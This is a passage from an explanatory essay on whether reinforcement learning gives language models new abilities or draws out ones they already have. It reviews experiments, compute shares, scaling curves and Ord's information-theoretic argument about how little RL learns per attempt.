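So RL extended the model's range only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability, where it usually failed but sometimes succeeded. This explains Yue and colleagues' results well, because the internet is full of the sort of mathematics and programming they tested.

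The researchers also varied how much of the pretraining data concerned a particular setting, such as schools instead of zoos. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Pretraining had to provide some basis for the hard problems but did not need to teach them.

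Developers can deliberately provide that basis through midtraining. With the same total computing power, midtraining followed by RL did 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest problems.

The second condition exists because RL needs some early successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then chose ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten just out of reach, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those twenty. After that, they trained the model with RL, and they repeated the cycle three times.

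Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, RL combined with about 60 worked solutions from a teacher raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's examples clearly mattered, so RL alone does not explain the gain. But so few examples can hardly have covered each test problem. They more likely gave the model a few approaches that it could then practise and extend through RL.

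Pretraining must supply what Chen and colleagues (2025), in work that Qu summarises, call coverage, which is the probability that a model assigns to good answers. According to their coverage principle, coverage determines how well later training and search will work, and a model's average prediction loss is a poor guide to their success.

Developers can't judge a base model's readiness for RL by its loss alone. Suppose one model gives the correct solution to a problem a probability of 1 in 100, and another gives it 1 in 1,000,000. RL can easily learn from the first and will get almost nothing from the second. Their total loss on that solution differs by log 10,000, or about 9.2. If the solution is 1,000 tokens long, the difference is less than 0.01 per token, which slightly better predictions of punctuation could outweigh. This supports Gwern's argument that the last small improvements in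 prediction matter most.

Qu proposed to predict the gain from RL with two measurements of the base model. One is how often it produces a complete solution. The other is how well it performs each component skill on its own. To test this, Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems mixed two to four operations. For Qwen3-1.7B the results were:

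| Training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% | 17.2% | 3.3% | 37.6% |

The first model carried out each operation perfectly but learned nothing from RL, because it never produced a complete solution. The last model failed every test of G in isolation but sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution, and RL built on that. Component skills were therefore a poor predictor of whether RL would help in this experiment. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions.

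Testing can miss even complete solutions that a model occasionally produces. Google's Gemma-3-1B, taught F and G separately, also scored 0% at pass@64 on the test problems, but RL raised its accuracy to an average of 48%. Qu later found in the records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for RL to start from.

### The argument from support

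Some researchers argue that RL can never take a model beyond its base model's support, meaning the set of outputs to which the base model gives nonzero probability. They reason that RL strengthens only answers the model produces, and a model never produces an answer that has zero probability.

Each step is correct, but the conclusion rules out almost nothing. A language model gives some probability to every token, so its support includes every proof and program that fits within its length limit, including those nobody has found.

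Sampling software can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues, for example, let their models choose only among the likeliest tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. But researchers can change this setting. The practical limit is the number of attempts they can run.

That limit moves as the model learns. Suppose a hard problem requires 20 decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts. With 768 attempts per update, as in the Manufactoria experiment, RL would produce about one success every 1,400 updates. Suppose the developer instead starts with problems that need only 5 such decisions. The base model solves 1 in 32 of these, or about 24 per update. If training on them raises the model's success at each decision to 90%, and this carries over to longer problems, it will solve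 the 20-decision problem 12% of the time.

Throughout training, the model produced only outputs that the base model already had some chance of producing. But the base model would have had a 0.02% chance of solving the hard problem in 256 attempts, and most people would say that the trained model had learned to do something new. Whether to call this elicitation depends on how many attempts we allow the base model. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) define a model's boundary as what it could solve with unlimited attempts, which would include almost every problem, but they allow 64 attempts in their experiments.

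### Do the findings apply to leading models?

The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the 175 billion that GPT-3 had in 2020, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The training was also usually short. Because of these limits, the results probably underestimate how much RL can create new abilities.

In the Manufactoria experiment, a researcher who stopped 400 updates after the switch to full-pass rewards would have concluded that RL had failed. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, mainly in formatting, while reasoning improved more slowly. A short run therefore mostly shows the early changes, which largely draw out existing abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether RL on a much larger scale could overtake the base model.

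Computing power also affects what RL can find. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a team that samples 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of seeing a success, while a team that samples 1,000 has a 63% chance. A large company can therefore train on some problems that a university doesn't have enough computing power to use.

With a larger base model, more of the gain from RL on familiar mathematics might come from drawing out existing abilities, because the model can already solve more problems and RL has less to add. Developers can respond by choosing harder problems, as long as they can find or create some that a program can check.

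RL should need occasional successes at any scale, since this follows from the update rule. R1-Zero is consistent with this, because its base model already solved some AIME problems before RL. The finding that RL adds no new abilities is much less safe to generalize. It comes mainly from subjects that pretraining covers well, and in the controlled experiments, it did not hold outside them.

### From mathematics to agents

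Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, understates how much an agent changes when a rare success becomes a regular one. Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem take only time, but an agent often can't retry a task without consequences. If it books the right train once in 256 attempts, it may also have bought 255 wrong tickets. General agency includes adjusting to results over many steps, so reliability is part of the ability.

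Repeated attempts also can't replace interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up who the director is and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search can't do this, however often it starts again. Zhai and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions in two ways, by RL and by copying expert solutions. They then counted how many of 100 problems of each kind the models could solve in 64 attempts:

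| Kind of problem | Before training | After copying experts | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL creates new abilities when a task requires several dependent steps, but their evidence is thin. On the dependent searches, the model solved five problems after RL that it had not solved before, and failed one that it had. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

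The comparison with copying gives stronger evidence. The RL model solved nine of these problems that the copying model could not, while the copying model solved only one that the RL model could not. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Both models had trained on the same questions, so this supports Silver and colleagues' claim that a learner gains something by acting that it does not get from a fixed record. But the record had only 200 examples, and the copying model might have done better with a larger or more varied one.

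Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested agents on programming with feedback, tool use, database queries and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The RL models stayed ahead of the models they started from as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics.

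Zhu and colleagues put a small Qwen model into the same situations before and after RL and scored its next action. RL did not improve its actions in general. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of FrozenLake situations. After a deliberate mistake, however, it chose the better action in 67.3% and 65.7% of situations, respectively. It then completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, up from 22.9% before RL, and 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, up from 38.6%.

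RL therefore improved recovery from errors the most, and pretraining prepares models poorly for that. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that RL contributes something specific to agency. It also explains how results from mathematics can be misleading. When each attempt is a single answer with no response from outside, a fresh attempt is a good substitute for recovering from a mistake.

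Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the model before RL was to produce the trained agent's actions on computer tasks. Each action was nearly as likely under that model as the model's own actions. But over a whole successful run, the trained model gave the full text, including the reasoning, a probability about 10⁹⁹ times as high as the earlier model did. That figure exaggerates the difference, since many other wordings would have led to the same actions. Even so, the pattern resembles the example of 20 decisions, in which the base model could manage every step but not the complete sequence.

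During training on the programming tasks, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331, but the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, the RL models lost most of their lead, and on some tasks they did worse than before RL. An agent like this is risky for work such as payments or database changes, where it may not be able to undo its first mistake. Zhu and colleagues got better results, with less decline in the quality of single steps, by varying the number of turns they allowed the agent during RL.

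## How large a part of training reinforcement learning has become

If RL is only the cherry, it should be a small part of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek used less than 4% as much computing power for R1-Zero's RL as for its pretraining, but six months later xAI appeared to be using about the same amount for both. RL is still a tiny part of training when measured by information, as LeCun did in 2016.

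### Shares of computing power

The clearest public figure is for R1-Zero, whose RL took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs, or 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They also report that RL computing power grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a chart from the Grok 4 launch video in which RL seems to have used as much computing power as pretraining.

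| Date | Model | Amount of RL | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | GPU-hours |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | More than 10 times o1's | Growth in RL, with no share of the total |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | Bars in a launch video |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | More than 10% of pretraining | The budget for all training after pretraining, including RL |
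| 2026 | Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Not disclosed | – |

OpenAI has never published RL's share of training for o1 or o3. Ord suggests that RL might have added 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to that of o3, but he offers these numbers as an illustration. The developers of open models disclose more about their methods, but not RL's share. The technical summary in Interconnects' review of the 2026 recipes lists the training stages of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra without giving that share for any of them. Some of these recipes would also be hard to classify because their final stage mixes RL and imitation.

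Most of the computing power in RL goes into generating attempts. For the open model Olmo 3, Lambert reports that generating attempts took 5 to 14 times as much computing power as learning from them, and that the GPUs doing the learning were idle about 75% of the time. If the ratio was similar for R1-Zero, its parameter updates took about 0.25 to 0.6% as much computing power as pretraining. But the total for RL should include generating the attempts, because learning by trial and error requires them.

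GPU-hours probably overstate RL's share of the calculations done in training. During RL, a model generates text one token at a time. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post on the blog beren.io, points out that memory speed limits this process. A GPU therefore does fewer calculations in an hour of generating text than in an hour of pretraining, where it can process many tokens at once.

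These figures show that RL is no longer always a small part of training. But Grok 4 may not be typical, and the evidence for it comes from its developer's own promotional chart.

### What more reinforcement learning achieves

A developer could spend half its computing power on RL and get little in return. Khatri and colleagues therefore measured how performance grows with the amount of RL, in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the same problems many times, and regularly tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

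R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the computing power spent on RL, and R(C) is the resulting pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose R₀ is 21%, A is 61%, B is 2 and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours. (A and B are close to values in the study, while R₀ and C_mid are invented.) The pass rate is then 41% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 53% after 4,000, 59% after 8,000 and 60% after 16,000. The last doubling takes 8,000 more GPU-hours and raises the pass rate by less than two percentage points.

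Khatri and colleagues tested whether the curve could predict results. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000. The model's later performance closely followed the prediction. The run used their own recipe, ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques.

The height of the ceiling depended on several choices:

- Numerical precision: the software that generates answers and the software that learns from them calculate slightly different probabilities. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.
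- The RL algorithm: two newer ways of calculating the update reached a much higher ceiling than a popular variant of GRPO.
- Length of answers: allowing about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.
- Batch size: using more problems in each update had a similar effect.
- The model: Llama 4 Scout, a much larger network, had a far higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL computing power.

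Other details, such as how to average the loss, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some choices mattered less when combined with the others. For example, with the rest of ScaleRL in place, returning to the less precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model.

The precision result shows that a plateau in RL doesn't necessarily mean the model has no more ability to draw out, since rounding error was part of the reason RL leveled off at 52%. The result for Scout fits the pretraining-first view better, because a stronger starting model gained much more from the same kind of RL. Lambert cites a similar finding from Xiaomi's MiMo, that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limits what RL can achieve. However, Scout differs from the smaller model in design and training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which of these raised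 the ceiling.

The curve also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Performance may level off partly because the model runs out of problems it can still learn from, in which case new problems would let it improve again. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at amounts of computing power that most RL runs never reach. Before that, a simpler rule fits about as well, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both rules reliably predicted mathematics results up to twice the computing power used to fit them, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Planning is closer to agency than mathematics is, so ScaleRL's curves are a poor guide to how far RL can improve agents.

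### Ord's case that cheap gains are ending

Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much RL, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times as much computing power for thinking about each problem, it rose from about 20% to 80%. The rise from RL was roughly half as large, so Ord estimates that RL would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, since accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL grew 10,000-fold.

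Ord argues that scaling up RL has been cheap only because it started from almost nothing. If pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost from 101 to 110. If RL already costs 100, a tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. He roughly estimates that it would take a million times as much RL to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. He thinks that companies had already increased RL by about that much by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that they could not afford to do it again. In a later version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he says there may be "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before RL stops being cheap to scale up.

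Ord also attributes most of the gain from reasoning training to longer thinking. In one comparison of two Claude models, RL improved the answers somewhat at the same length, but the bigger improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens. This raises costs, because the company pays for the extra tokens every time somebody uses the model. It is a weaker reason to give RL less credit, since Ord also says that RL enabled the model to use the extra tokens productively.

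The research organisation Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, but considers the evidence on RL too thin for strong conclusions. Ord had read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. His later version partly addresses this by including a copy of the o1 chart that shows the relative amounts of computing power.

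Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better methods make the curve steeper. ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on comparable tests, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was such a small part of training costs. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year, so long thinking may be expensive only temporarily.

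Agents have kept improving since Ord wrote. The time horizon METR measures for agents more than quadrupled in the seven months between GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so progress had not generally slowed by then. This doesn't refute Ord, because he expected at least one more jump, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of this one came from RL.

### The bit argument applied to language models

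When a task has only two outcomes, pass and fail, the result carries at most one bit of information. How much it carries on average depends on the probability of success, p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% success rate, the success-or-failure result of an attempt carries 1 bit of information on average. At 1% it carries only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure adds little information. At one success in 10,000 attempts, it carries about 0.0015 bits.

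Prediction, by contrast, teaches a model more when the model gave the right token a lower probability. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel points out that a model learns −log₂ p bits from seeing a token to which it gave a probability of p. At 1% this is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as RL gets from one attempt with the same chance of success.

Ord estimates the information per token in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A network that already knows how common each token is would learn about 11 bits, and for most of pretraining it can use the context to guess so well that about 3 bits remain. In RL, one result may follow 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and Ord guesses that the longest agent tasks take a million. For every 10,000 tokens,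 the model therefore receives about this much information:

| Kind of training | Bits per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Prediction, at 3 bits per token | 30,000 |
| RL on 10,000-token answers, 50% success | 1 |
| RL on 10,000-token answers, 1% success | 0.08 |
| RL on million-token tasks, 50% success | 0.01 |

R1-Zero shows how much RL's share of training can depend on whether it is measured by computing power or by information. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during RL and learned at most one bit about whether each was right, or 5.3 million bits in total. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would supply 30 trillion bits. On these assumptions, RL used about a twenty-seventh as much computing power as pretraining and supplied less than a five-millionth as much information.

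Ord suggests that this shortage of information helps to explain why RL scales slowly, but it can do so only if the shortage gets worse during training. If RL always got the same small fraction of the information that pretraining gets, it would need more computing power to reach each level of performance, but its curve would be no flatter. The shortage can get worse when answers grow longer, as R1-Zero's did, because the model then has to write more tokens for each result.

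Developers can also give the model more than one bit per attempt by awarding partial credit, scoring intermediate steps, or having a specialist model correct every token, as in Xiaomi's recipe. Ord doubts that a model can get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

### Why a few bits can matter so much

Those two-thirds of a megabyte helped to raise R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME about fivefold, a larger effect than the number of bits would suggest. Ord acknowledges that the value of information depends on what it is about. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Patel likewise calls the bits from RL "very valuable", partly because written solutions rarely include the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

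The beren.io post argues that RL is efficient because the few bits of information it provides all concern the task, while the useful bits in pretraining are mixed with a lot of noise. RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible with pretraining. The post calls its explanation for RL's efficiency speculative.

One of its arguments is unconvincing. It notes that RL works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, even though fine-tuning gives the model a target at every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which answers passed, and RL gets that too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a bit from RL is worth more than a bit from pretraining.

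Better evidence comes from LoRA, a method that leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the smallest LoRA addition has 8,192 parameters, about 0.05% of the table's 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that small additions work as well for RL as training the whole network. The company expected this from the bit argument, because a learner that receives little information needs little room to store it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the same reason for recommending small additions for RL, but warns that LoRA does worse than full training when a fine-tuning data set contains more information than the addition can store.

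The LoRA result supports both sides of the dispute over bits. It suggests that a network has to store little during RL, as the counts imply, but it also shows that storing so little can be enough for the full benefit. The amount of information is therefore a poor measure of the improvement. A small addition can have a large effect because the rest of the network already encodes so much knowledge. The beren.io post similarly argues that RL can teach a task if the pretrained model needs to change by only a few bits, but can't teach a language from scratch.

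Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a system's abilities more than their depth. RL can make a system superhuman at a narrow task, as with Go. But pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't have in mind, which is why users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers hadn't expected. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL's share of training grows. If he is right, the shortage matters more for general agency, which requires breadth, than for any single skill.

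Current models fit this in some respects. Patel asks how models that are world-class at coding competitions can still leave obvious bugs in ordinary software. He suspects that RL strengthens simple habits suited to particular kinds of problem, because the model rarely tries the more general approach of stepping back to think. But information may not be the only cause of the unevenness. In a passage from April 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy attributes the dramatic progress in programming both to the fact that a program can check the results and to companies putting most of their effort into work that businesses will pay for.

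Karpathy argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*) that RL is terrible but that everything else is much worse. His two positions are compatible, since a method can waste most of the computing power it uses and still be the best one available for tasks that a program can check.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

Some researchers have tried to combine pretraining and RL by using RL on ordinary text. The simplest version would reward a network for guessing the next token correctly. This can't replace pretraining from the start, because an untrained network might need tens of thousands of guesses to get each token right.

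Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method that researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere proposed in 2025, avoids this by starting with a model that can already reason. The model reasons before it predicts the next token of an existing text, and receives a reward if the prediction is right. This turns almost any document into a source of problems with checkable answers, so developers no longer need to find mathematics or coding tasks. But it takes a lot of computation. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each prediction, it receives at most 10 bits of information per 10,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 bits in normal pretraining.

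RLP, also from 2025, uses a graded reward. It compares the probability of the actual next token x with and without the model's thought:

reward = log p(x | context, thought) − log p(x | context)

Suppose the text continues with "77". If a thought raises the probability of that token from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the thought instead lowers it to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. The model can therefore learn from a thought that raises the probability only slightly, even if the model's most likely prediction is still wrong.

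Neither method shows which kind of learning is responsible for what the model learns. The model learns from the consequences of its own thoughts, as in RL, but human-written text still supplies the right answers. Most of the computing power would go into generating thoughts, so a company using these methods at scale could report that RL had become most of its training, even though nearly all the information still came from existing text.

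### Lambert's reading of the cake

Lambert has used LeCun's cake to describe language models since 2024, and his view of the cherry has changed as RL has grown. In December 2024, he wrote in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* that the cherry had "finally been realized". OpenAI had just previewed a service that would let customers train its models by RL on their own tasks, with as few as dozens of examples. Lambert thought LeCun seemed to have been right, because self-supervised learning still took most of the computing power and RL could improve a model with very little data. But he added that many people who had seen o1 thought RL might be doing even better than LeCun predicted.

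In his 2026 lecture on reasoning models, Lambert still compares pretraining to the sponge, fine-tuning to the icing and RL to the cherry. He now says that with agents, RL "may be more than just the cherry in compute", although the cake still describes the shape of training. He leaves open how developers will divide computing power between pretraining and RL over the next ten years, and how far reasoning training can go without better pretraining data.
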